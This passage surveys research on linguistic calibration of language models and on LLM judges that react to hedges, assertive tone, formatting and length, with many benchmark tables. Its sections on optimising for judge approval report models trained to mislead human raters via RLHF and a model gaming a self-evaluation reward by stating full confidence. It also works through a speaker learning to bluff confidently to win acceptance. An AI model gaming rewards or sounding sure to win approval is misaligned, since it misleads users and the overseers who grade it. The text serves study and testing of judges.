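The trained model could also be rude when it was confident. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that it often stressed how easy or obvious a question was, as in the "Duh" after its Pearl Harbor answer. The listener's instructions concern only confidence, so a dismissive reply scores well if it sounds sure. The team says people might find such a teammate annoying, and leaves training for both calibration and politeness to future work.

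### A reader who uses the content

LACIE hides the answer from the listener and asks for a yes or no. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead shows a simulated reader everything the speaker wrote, and the reader uses it to answer a related question with probabilities.

Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if readers make calibrated forecasts from its text. For example, a doctor who reads a model's note about a patient might give one condition a 60% chance and another a 30% chance. If the model is linguistically calibrated, diagnoses that readers give a 60% chance turn out to be right 60% of the time. This definition works for a paragraph containing many claims, which can't be simply right or wrong as a whole.

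They train the model with a reward based on the reader's forecast:

reward = log(probability that the reader gives to the right answer)

The label determines which of the reader's probabilities counts toward the reward. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that the expected reward is highest only when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. For example, if answers A, B and C have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being right, the reader maximizes its expected reward by giving exactly those probabilities.

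| Forecast the text leads to (A, B, C) | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.90 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | −1.10 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | −1.85 |

The accurate forecast does best, hedging everything equally does worse, and bluffing does worst. But under LACIE's ordering, if the threshold is 57%, a speaker with a 60% chance of being right should sound as sure as one with a 99% chance.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, called summary distillation, the base model writes many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merges them into one paragraph that gives each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared, such as 90% for an answer found in nine paragraphs out of ten. Fine-tuning on these summaries teaches the speaker to express different levels of confidence. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the speaker to write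 the kinds of paragraphs that earn higher rewards.

Asking people or a large commercial model for every forecast would have been slow and expensive, so the team trained two smaller models instead. One extracts the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. These probabilities need not add up to 100%, so a speaker could get the reader to give 100% to several answers at once. The team therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the total and 1. A speaker that inflated every probability by a factor *s* above 1 would gain log *s* but lose more than *s* − 1, which is always larger than log *s*. A second penalty limits how far the speaker can drift from its first-stage version, to keep it from exploiting flaws in the small readers.

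The correctness-only baseline was also trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward for text that gives the right answer. On TriviaQA, the linguistically calibrated model had much lower calibration error than this baseline and was at least as accurate, with both human and simulated readers. The result also held on science and biomedical questions with a simulated reader. The simulated reader was not fully independent, because the small readers were trained on a large model's forecasts, but the human results agreed closely with the simulated ones.

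The team also had the model write biographies, which it had not been trained to do. In its biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One designer, it gave 75% confidence to one claim about his career and 50% to another, and said it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so the model was right to express doubt, but both of its alternatives were wrong. Even the model from the first stage wrote more accurate biographies than the correctness-only model. Band and colleagues attribute this to the first-stage model making more claims that were correct but less precise. A model can therefore raise its accuracy by being vague, and the reward for trivia paragraphs may not discourage this.

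Band and colleagues argue that abstaining is also a poor outcome, because it gives the reader no plausible answers to weigh. The criticism is fair for the base models trained with LACIE, which declined nearly a third of the questions but might have given hedged answers to many of them.

Band and colleagues' approach has a different weakness. Their trained model often states its confidence as a percentage, which almost any reader interprets in the same way, so the results are less informative about phrases such as "I believe" or about implicit cues. They recommend studying how closely models and people agree on ambiguous phrases. LACIE's listener responds to such phrases and implicit cues, but only by accepting or rejecting an answer.

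Both approaches rely on the model to set aside its own knowledge when it simulates a person. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) tests this for simulated readers of science news. Models that simply answered the questions were far more accurate than people and never said "I don't know", and giving them a persona changed little. The biggest improvements came from adding an "I don't know" option and having the model list several possible answers with probabilities. The simulated readers still knew too much before reading and said "I don't know" too often after reading a tweet, so the study uses them to compare texts, not to replace tests on people. The problem is probably milder for Band and colleagues, since a reader can copy a stated percentage without knowing the subject.

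### Later methods with and without a listener

Some newer methods keep the listener but change what it judges. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to predict which image people prefer. A frozen copy of a model acts as the listener and reads the speaker's reasoning without its final choice. The reward is

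reward = format + 0.5 × (1 if the choice is right) + 0.5 × max(0, *p* − 0.5)

where *p* is the probability that the listener gives to the correct image and the format term checks the layout. The listener's part can add at most 0.25, half as much as a right choice. Because *p* is the probability of the *correct* image, a persuasive argument for the wrong one earns nothing from the listener. The method improved accuracy over training without the listener, including on data unlike the training set, but its goal is better reasoning and not better calibrated confidence.

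*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) rewards a speaker for communicating content, without scoring confidence. The speaker writes a summary, a listener uses it to answer a question, and the speaker's reward depends on how closely that answer matches the correct one.

Other methods drop the listener and ask the speaker for a number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the reward used in one of them, RLCR:

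reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

Here *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *c* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule.

| | Says 90% | Says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Wrong | −0.81 | −0.01 |

RLCR, like LACIE, gives a confident mistake the lowest score. But RLCR scores a doubtful right answer above a doubtful wrong one, while LACIE does the reverse. RLCR therefore never scores a wrong answer above a right one.

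Methods like this learn only from the confidence levels that the speaker produces during training. If a model says 95% in every sampled reply, it never learns that 40% would have received a higher reward. LACIE has a similar limit because its pairs come from the ten replies that Mistral-7B wrote to each question. If all ten sounded sure, that question cannot teach the speaker to hedge. Band and colleagues' first stage reduces this problem by teaching the speaker to use a range of confidence levels before it receives any rewards.

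Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the problem by training on the probability the model gives to every possible number, including those it doesn't write. For confidence levels *i* from 0 to *N*, the loss is

loss = Σ *qᵢ* × (*y* − *i*/*N*)²

where *qᵢ* is the probability of writing level *i* and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is wrong and the model gives 70% to writing "90" and 30% to writing "20", the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about 0.58. Lowering it means moving probability towards small numbers.

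The team also retrained LACIE on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and compared it with ConfTuner. The table gives the average calibration error on five datasets, calculated from the percentages the models stated.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| LACIE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| ConfTuner | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

LACIE reduced the average calibration error for all three models, but by much less than ConfTuner. It made calibration worse in three of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, including Llama on TruthfulQA, where the error rose from 0.38 to 0.44. This doesn't contradict the original TruthfulQA result, which measured truthfulness on a different model. The comparison favours ConfTuner because it trains the stated number directly, while LACIE trains wording for a listener to interpret. Still,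 LACIE's benefits don't seem to carry over well to stated percentages.

DPO itself may be part of the reason. *LoVeC* (2025) trained models to attach confidence scores to statements in long texts, and compared DPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of replies and rewards those that score above the group's average. On a correct sentence, the models trained with GRPO gave higher confidence scores more probability than lower ones. The models trained with DPO got this order only partly right, and sometimes ranked irrelevant words among the scores. *LoVeC* recommends GRPO when there is enough computing power and DPO as an alternative that needs less.

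Training a model to state its confidence as a number can also go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) rewards a model when the confidence it states for each sentence is close to a target that reflects its own uncertainty. A second reward, based on the Brier score, keeps the stated confidence in line with the facts, because earlier work had found that bringing confidence closer to either the model's uncertainty or the facts could move it away from the other. Standard reinforcement learning often made the model write nonsense, so the method adds a penalty for that.

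Another approach leaves the speaker model unchanged and rewrites its answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* starts from a calibrated confidence score and uses retrieved examples to put that confidence into words. This improved calibration by up to 58% across three question-answering datasets and five model families. The method represents a phrase such as "probably" by the range of probabilities that different readers might take from it, whereas LACIE's listener gives each phrase a single score.

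## Judges asked for correctness that respond to wording

LACIE's listener reacts to tone because it is instructed to. Most judges are instead asked whether an answer is right, or which of two answers is better, so rewording an answer without changing its content shouldn't change the verdict. Researchers test this by giving a judge the same answer in different tones and counting how often the verdict changes.

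### Hedged answers with the right answer in view

The first part of EMBER, the benchmark in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, should make judging correctness easy because it gives the judge a reference answer. It contains 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, to questions from TriviaQA and a similar set called Natural Questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o made two more versions of each answer, one with a strengthener and one with a weakener, and the team corrected about 2% of them by hand. The team drew these markers from the 20 strengtheners and 20 weakeners that language models use most, in proportion to how often models use them.

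The judge sees the question, the reference answer and one version of the model's answer, and replies "yes" or "no" when asked if the model's answer is correct. The table shows how many of GPT-4's 844 right answers each of the five judges accepted.

| Judge | Plain | With a strengthener | With a weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
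| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right answers when they were hedged. GPT-4o lost 19 points, far more than Llama-3-70B. Borderline answers can't explain this, because GPT-4o accepted 98.4% of the plain right answers to the TriviaQA questions but only 76.7% of the hedged ones. Its acceptance rate for New Bing's right answers fell less, from 88.9% to 82.3%.

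The figures for GPT-4 Turbo combine the study's separate results for the two question sets. The study's main table seems to swap this judge's results for right and wrong answers, and the team describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favours answers with markers. If the columns are switched back, GPT-4 Turbo behaves much like the other judges, though the markers affect it only slightly.

Weakeners also made judges accept fewer wrong answers. Llama-3-8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's 156 wrong answers when they were plain and 13% when they were hedged. Its accuracy on wrong answers improved, but only because it rejected more answers, whether right or wrong.

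People marked 84.4% of GPT-4's answers as correct. With GPT-4o as the grader, the figure would be 81% for plain versions and 64% for hedged versions of the same answers. A model that began hedging every answer would therefore appear to have become much less accurate.

EMBER also reports a verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that change when only the epistemic markers change:

verdict switch rate = share changing from correct to incorrect + share changing from incorrect to correct

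Here "correct" means that the verdict matches the human label. For GPT-4o judging GPT-4's right answers with weakeners, the rate of changed verdicts is 19.4% + 0.4%, or 19.8%. Only the separate figures show the direction of the bias. The rate also includes any verdicts that would have changed if the judge had read the same prompt twice.

Some of the weakeners may do more than express doubt. A judge could take "I cannot provide a definitive answer" (10% of weakeners) or "I don't know" (4%) as a refusal to answer, and "seems unlikely" (7%) as a denial. One hedged answer in the benchmark opens by declining to be definitive, then names the actor and character the question asks about. The team checked that the markers fitted naturally but didn't report results for each phrase, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from these ambiguous ones.

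People's accuracy, unlike the model judges', barely changed with the wording. Nine participants, three for each version, judged 100 answers each and saw a reference answer, as the models did. They were right 87.3% of the time on both plain answers and answers with strengtheners, and 87.0% of the time on answers with weakeners, a difference of one judgment out of 300. They agreed with one another somewhat less on the answers with weakeners.

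The sample is large enough to distinguish people from GPT-4o, whose accuracy over all 2,000 answers fell by about 10 points with weakeners, but not from Llama-3-70B, whose accuracy fell by about one point. The result also applies only to people who can check the answers. Participants in LACIE's human study had no reference answer, and they accepted far fewer wrong answers from the model that hedged more.

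### Plain answers did better than emphatic ones

The second part of EMBER shows that judges do not always reward confidence. It has 823 instructions, each with a right and a wrong response, and the judge must pick the right one without a reference answer. In one example, the instruction asks for the first prime number above 50. The right response gives 53 in uncertain terms, and the wrong one gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty". Each judge sees every pair in both orders to cancel out position bias.

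The table shows how often three of the judges picked the right response.

| Right response | Wrong response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | hedged | 94.1% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| plain | emphatic | 84.1% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| plain | plain | 77.0% | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| emphatic | plain | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| hedged | emphatic | 52.2% | 75.8% | 90.3% |
| hedged | plain | 46.8% | 72.0% | 88.3% |

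In this test, judges preferred plain statements to emphatic ones and emphatic ones to hedged ones. All five were more accurate when a strengthener was added to the wrong response and less accurate when one was added to the right response. When the right response was hedged, they were least accurate if the wrong one was plain.

Rathi and colleagues found that people also rely on plain answers more than on answers with strengtheners, so the judges' ranking isn't strange. But some of the penalty for emphasis may come from how the team added the markers, since a judge might reasonably mark down a clumsy sentence. In one benchmark response, five seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds, and other strengtheners are labels such as "Certainty level: high".

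The pairs also show that accuracy alone can hide how much wording affects a judge. When both responses were hedged, Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of its verdicts, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points because almost as many verdicts became wrong as became right.

Llama-3-70B's robustness seems to depend on the task. It lost 3 points when judging GPT-4's right answers with a reference, and 16.5 points on pairs where only the right response was hedged. A further test used it to compare responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, where both responses might be right, or neither. It preferred GPT-4o 58.6% of the time when neither model's responses had markers, and 22.8% of the time after the team added weakeners to GPT-4o's responses.

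One explanation is that hedges affect a judge more when it has less evidence. GPT-4o's results don't fit this well, since it lost 19 points with a reference answer and only 5 on the pairs without one. A yes-or-no question may let a judge reject a hedged answer outright, while a choice between two responses forces it to compare their content. Telling Llama-3-70B that markers could be deceptive did not remove the problem, and neither did asking it to reason first.

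### Measuring a preference for confident worse answers

The judges in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier, and its wrong responses are deliberately wrong. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark closer to everyday grading. It starts with pairs of chatbot responses that people have ranked. For each stylistic feature, Gemini 2.0 Flash adds it to the worse response and weakens or removes it in the better one, while trying to keep the content the same.

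In the test for assertiveness, the worse response sounds surer than the better one. In one example from the data that Zhou and colleagues made for training judges, the request is for "2 plus 2 but spooky". The better response gives 4 in a spooky voice, while the worse one claims the answer is "undoubtedly" 666.

Their measure covers only the verdicts that the judge originally got right:

bias sensitivity rate = right verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite / all originally right verdicts

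They tested 18 judges of three kinds: general-purpose models that judge by following a prompt, specialised judges with extra training in evaluation, and reward models that give each response a single score. Developers often use reward models to train other models. The table shows nine of the judges. "Specific detail" means numbers and technical terms that make an answer look precise, which is an implicit confidence cue.

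| Judge | Kind | Assertive wording | Emotional tone | Specific detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general-purpose | 5.9% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2 | general-purpose | 9.0% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini | general-purpose | 10.3% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general-purpose | 11.6% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | general-purpose | 17.7% | 10.6% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | general-purpose | 35.3% | 22.3% | 45.5% |
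| Selene 1 Mini | specialised | 43.8% | 20.6% | 25.9% |
| Prometheus 7B | specialised | 68.4% | 51.4% | 68.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | reward model | 6.3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

Assertive wrong answers misled some judges much more often than others. Prometheus 7B changed more than two thirds of its correct verdicts when the worse response was made assertive, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 5.9%, or about 18 of 306. Special training as an evaluator didn't protect judges from assertive wording, since the four specialised judges had rates between 26% and 68%.

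The low rates may not reflect any bias. An unbiased judge can still change its verdict on close pairs, and this measure counts only changes from right to wrong. Across the benchmark's twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Prometheus 7B changed 1,251 from right to wrong and 352 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by 20 points. For one version of Skywork-Reward-V2, chance could explain the difference between the two counts.

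The benchmark may also make strong judges look better than they are. After the rewriting, Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each pair again and kept only those where its choice matched the original human ranking. This removed 149 of the 500 assertiveness pairs. Some rewrites had probably made the originally worse response the better one, but in other pairs the confident tone may have misled Gemini. If so, the filter removed some of the pairs most likely to mislead a strong judge. Two people later checked 16 of the remaining assertiveness pairs and found that the ranking still held in 15.

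The test also makes the worse response sound more certain and may make the better one sound less certain, so a judge could switch because it rewards assertiveness or because it penalizes tentativeness. EMBER's results suggest that a penalty for doubt may explain much of the switching, at least in judges from 2024. Newer judges may be more robust to the combination, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in the similar test by Yin and colleagues.

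### Putting the cue on the better answer

If a test adds emphasis only to the worse answer, a judge that penalizes emphasis will look robust, or even become more accurate. The October 2026 study *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* shows how much this can matter. It uses CALM, an earlier collection of tests for judge bias, but in several tests it adds the cue to either the better or the worse answer.

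The study covers seven language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Five of the language models date from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol. The other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were judges in the original CALM tests.

Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, the team sent each original prompt twice to measure how often a judge's verdict changed without any cue. They subtracted this share from the share of verdicts that changed with the cue, and counted a judge as biased only if the difference, called the excess, was reliably above 5 percentage points. Without the subtraction, ordinary inconsistency would have counted as bias for one decision model, Solar Decide, which changed about one in ten of its verdicts on repeated prompts from one of the two question sets.

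Invented citations show most clearly why it matters which answer gets the added feature. For a typical decision model, adding a citation to the worse answer raised accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer cut it to 41%. The judges were marking down answers with these citations, so a test that put them only on worse answers would have made the bias look like good judgment. Part of the distrust may be deserved, since the citations were fake and some were implausible.

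The closest CALM comes to testing hedging or assertiveness is its test of emotional tone, in which a model rewrote one of the two answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. This was the strongest bias in the decision models, and all eight had it. The 2026 language models reacted to tone in much the same way, and no less strongly than the two older judges.

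These results may also explain why emotional tone looked nearly harmless for the best judges in JudgeBiasBench. The emotional answer there was always the worse one, so a judge that disliked emotional answers would still have picked the right answer.

The drop to 42% is hard to interpret, though, because both answers in these pairs reach the right result and the "better" one is only clearer and more coherent. An emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, so a judge asked to consider more than accuracy might have a good reason to switch. The team found that some rewrites tended to change the verdicts of nearly all the language models, while others changed almost none. Either those pairs are hard for any model, or the rewrites changed more than the tone. Settling this would require human judgments of the same pairs, which the study didn't include.

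Emotional tone and citations on the better answer changed even confident verdicts, so a judge's certainty does not protect against them. Other cues mostly changed close calls. They led decision models to change 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

A cue can also shift a judge's probability without changing its verdict. For citations, order, claimed majorities and emotional tone, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. Counting only verdict switches misses these shifts, which matter if the probability is used as a score.

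### How far adverse cues lower a score

Some judges score each answer on its own. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such judges, which scored answers from 1 to 10. The study took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and changed only how each answer was presented. Some changes were meant to make the answer look better, such as a note that most reviewers found it helpful, and others to make it look worse, such as a note that most found it unhelpful.

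| Judge | Average score, unchanged answers | Effect of favourable cues | Effect of unfavourable cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.27 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.42 | +0.07 | −0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.39 | +0.08 | −0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.48 | +0.10 | −0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.71 | +0.24 | −0.85 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.61 | +0.15 | −0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.53 | +0.18 | −0.94 |

Every judge lowered its scores for unfavourable cues far more than it raised them for favourable ones. The gap would be wider if the favourable average included all seven types of cue, but Xu and colleagues left out two that tended to lower scores. A note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score for it by about 0.46 points on average. Similarly, in EMBER, hedges hurt answers a lot and strengtheners didn't help them.

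Tone on its own had little effect in this study. Llama-3.1-8B scored answers about 0.17 points higher when they contained a few added scholarly terms, and 0.07 points lower when their tone was made unfavourable. An unfavourable majority lowered their scores by 1.56 points. The October study found a large effect of emotional tone, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies used different rewrites and judges, and the judges had different kinds of decision to make. A shift of a tenth of a point hardly matters to a score out of ten, but it can decide a choice between two correct answers.

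Xu and colleagues also looked inside three of the models. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. The team compared the activations for an answer with and without a cue, and looked for a consistent direction in which the cue moved them. They used only cases where the cue had changed the score by a substantial amount. They then moved the activations along this direction themselves:

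new activations = old activations + α × bias direction

With a positive α, the judge gave lower scores to unchanged answers, as if the unfavourable cue were present. With a negative α, it scored answers containing the cue close to their original scores. Moving the activations by the same amount in a random direction had less than a tenth of the effect. Using the direction for one type of cue on another type had an intermediate effect, so different cues seem to share some but not all of their mechanism.

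This is good evidence that these cues change scores through an identifiable process inside the model, not just through noise in its output. The team claims only that moving along the direction is enough to change the score, not that the judge always relies on it. They also used the directions to predict which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue. On three benchmarks kept out of training, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. They didn't test hedging or assertiveness separately among their seven types of cue, so it is unclear whether epistemic markers work through a similar direction.

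### Tone, formatting and length

A confident answer is often also longer and better laid out, so a judge that seems to reward confidence may be rewarding length or formatting. JudgeBiasBench tests for each of these biases separately. Except when testing length, Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs in which the worse response was at most twice as long as the better one. The table compares the bias sensitivity rates for five of the judges.

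| Judge | Assertive wording | Attractive formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 22.1% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 13.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 41.1% | 66.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | 6.3% | 20.4% | 15.5% |

Formatting affected 17 of the 18 judges more than assertive wording did, and length affected 15 of them more. A team that finds that its judge favours confident, well-organised answers should therefore check the effect of organisation first.

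The effect of length may have reversed in newer judges. In the October study, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five language models from 2026 marked them down. A correction that assumes judges favour long answers could therefore make a current judge's verdicts worse.

Implicit confidence cues are harder to separate from length, because adding detail makes an answer longer. Steyvers and colleagues found that length can be a confidence cue for human readers. EMBER avoids most of this difficulty by adding only a short phrase to an otherwise unchanged answer. To test an invented backstory or a paragraph of scholarly detail in the same way, researchers would need a second version of the answer with neutral text of the same length and layout.

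## Optimising for a judge's approval, and ways to test the judge

A judge that responds to wording does more harm when a team uses it to grade a model in training, because the model learns to use whatever wording the judge scores highly.

### When acceptance is the target

Suppose a speaker answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them right. A listener accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so its decisions help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A team then trains the speaker with a reward of 1 for every accepted answer and 0 for every rejected one. The speaker learns to sound sure about everything, until the listener accepts 98% of right and wrong answers alike.

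| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 400 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 150 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| All answers accepted | 55% | 98% |
| Precision | 73% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |

The reward has nearly doubled, though no answer has improved. Of the 430 extra acceptances, 340 are of wrong answers, which started with a lower acceptance rate. The reward even rises more for bluffing than for learning. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one in the speaker's usual tone would raise the chance of acceptance from 30% to 80%, while stating the wrong answer confidently raises it to 98%.

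If the reward includes a correctness label, it can give 1 point for an accepted right answer, −1 for an accepted wrong answer, and 0 for any answer the listener rejects. The speaker then starts with 400 − 150 = 250 points, and bluffing would reduce its score to 490 − 490 = 0. To raise its score, it has to hedge more of its wrong answers, sound surer about its right ones, or get more questions right. LACIE's ordering creates the same incentives because it ranks confident mistakes last.

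Even without any training, a team that chooses between models by acceptance rate can pick the less accurate one. If a model is right 70% of the time and hedges like the speaker at the start of the example, the listener accepts 65% of its answers. If a second model is right only half the time but always sounds sure, the listener accepts 98%.

A judge asked about correctness creates a weaker version of the same pressure. In EMBER, hedges made judges accept fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, so a model rewarded by such a judge would score higher by dropping its hedges, whether or not its answers were right. It would probably end up stating its answers plainly, since judges in that study preferred plain answers to both hedged and emphatic ones.

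### Approval that rises without correctness

Human raters can have the same effect as the listener in the example. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on people's preferences. People with limited time then checked the models' answers to questions about long passages and their solutions to programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

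*BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, 2026) tracks approval and correctness when the judge is the model itself. The researchers trained a small model to work out from images, sound and text who is talking in recorded meetings. For each utterance, the model names the speaker, says whom they are addressing, and states its confidence from 0 to 1. One of the rewards was a self-evaluation that averaged the probability the model gave to its answer, its score when asked to check that answer, and its stated confidence, which it could raise just by writing a higher number.

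The self-evaluation reward averaged 0.93 over the first 25 training steps and 1.00 over the last 25. The team trained the model with GRPO, which uses only differences in reward between sampled answers, so the reward provides no training signal once every answer scores 1.00.

The team compared this with a reward based on the direction of the voice, as measured by a microphone array. The model earned points if the person it named was sitting in that direction. A third reward used the true speaker labels. The table gives speaker accuracy on 9,498 test utterances, averaged over three training runs.

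| Reward | Accuracy | Lowest and highest run | Average stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.5% | | 1 on only 0.5% of answers | 0.39 |
| Self-evaluation | 59.9% | 54.3%, 64.8% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Self-evaluation, matched control | 50.7% | 35.7%, 61.3% | 1 | 0.49 |
| Measured direction | 64.5% | 62.1%, 66.4% | 1 | 0.36 |
| True labels | 64.9% | 62.8%, 66.4% | 0.99 | 0.34 |

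The first self-evaluation row shows an eight-point gain, but that version also trained the part of the answer naming the person addressed, which the direction reward left out. The matched control leaves it out too, and its average accuracy was slightly below the untrained model's, with one run as low as 35.7%. Accuracy seems to have drifted up or down by chance while approval stayed at its maximum. In a separate DPO experiment, the self-evaluation model labelled 98% of utterances as addressed to the whole group, when the true share was 40–50%.

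The comparison is rough because there were only three runs per reward. Lobandi and colleagues calculated intervals that account for the variation between runs. The direction reward led ordinary self-evaluation by 4.6 points (interval −1.0 to 10.1) and the matched control by 13.8 points (interval 3.1 to 28.6).

The confidence column shows that the calibration term failed even with perfect correctness labels, so errors in the direction measurement can't be the cause. The direction and label rewards both use RLCR's formula, *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *z* is correctness and *c* is stated confidence. A model that is right 65% of the time should state 0.65, for an average penalty of about 0.23 points per answer instead of 0.35 for always stating 1, but the trained models stated full confidence anyway.

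One possible reason is that improving accuracy offered a much larger gain. At full confidence, changing a wrong answer to a right one earns 2 points, while lowering the confidence to 0.65 saves 0.12. The training was also short, with 300 steps on 594 utterances, and a longer run might have achieved the smaller gain too. A label in the reward protected accuracy here but did not improve calibration, so a team has to measure the two separately.

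### Testing the judge

The most direct test is to rewrite only the tone of an answer and count how many verdicts change. The test should also repeat unchanged prompts to measure the judge's ordinary inconsistency, and try the new tone on both the better and the worse answer. Anyone using the judge as a grader should also run the test on answers from the trained model, because training can lead the model to phrasings that the original answers never contained.

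A judge's change of verdict may be reasonable if people would change theirs too. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this for formatting by showing five judges and two people the same 30 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one used headings and bullet points and the other was plain prose. The people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The two people agreed on barely half of the pairs, which suggests that neither version was better. EMBER gives a similar human baseline for tone, since hedges hardly affected its nine participants' accuracy.

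These tests need to be large to detect small biases. Soumik estimates that 400 paired comparisons can detect only differences of about 4 to 5 points or more. A judge that favours confident answers by 2 points could therefore pass, but a model trained on its verdicts would have an incentive to sound confident on every question.

Scoring tone and correctness separately shows which of them is rising. Comparing answers with a reference list gives the correctness score, and a masked listener gives the tone score. In the worked example, the listener's acceptance rate would climb from 55% to 98% while accuracy stayed flat. The same two scores can test a judge that is supposed to assess correctness. Among wrong answers, the judge shouldn't score the ones that sound confident higher than the ones that sound doubtful.

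A team can also check a reward before training starts. Lobandi and colleagues sampled about 1,600 answers from the untrained model and measured how well each reward separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.79 for the measured direction, 0.57 for self-evaluation, and 0.53 for stated confidence alone, which is close to guessing. For training, the most important comparison is between answers to the same question, where the measured direction scored 0.80 and self-evaluation 0.57. A reward with an AUROC near 0.5 mostly rewards something other than correctness.

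Listener models can't replace a test on people who don't know the answer. LACIE's listener model predicted the direction of the effect on people but not its size.

Using one listener for training and another for evaluation takes fewer resources. The idea predates LACIE. In *Calibrate your listeners!*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained speakers to describe things so that a neural listener could pick out the right one. The speakers drifted away from natural language, which the researchers traced to the listener giving high-confidence predictions for sentences unlike any in its training data. Speakers trained against a group of listeners instead also worked with new listeners.

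A new listener complicates the comparison because it would have scored the old answers differently too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on fixed sets of answers and found a different winner on each of three sets of paired comparisons. Scoring the untrained and trained speakers with both listeners, then comparing the changes, avoids this problem. If the training listener's AUROC rises by 20 points and the new one's by 3, most of the gain is specific to the first listener. A similar rise in both is weaker evidence, because two language models may reward the same phrases.

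Reporting false accepts separately prevents a good average from hiding them. The rate can be the share of wrong answers that are accepted or the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and one can change without the other. In the worked example, the listener accepts 30% of wrong answers before training, and 27% of accepted answers are wrong. If the speaker learned enough to be right 80% of the time and kept the same tone, the listener would still accept 30% of wrong answers, but only 9% of accepted answers would be wrong. Users can judge how far to trust an accepted answer from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, while the share of wrong answers accepted shows whether the tone gives any warning when the speaker is wrong.

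### Training the judge to resist the cue

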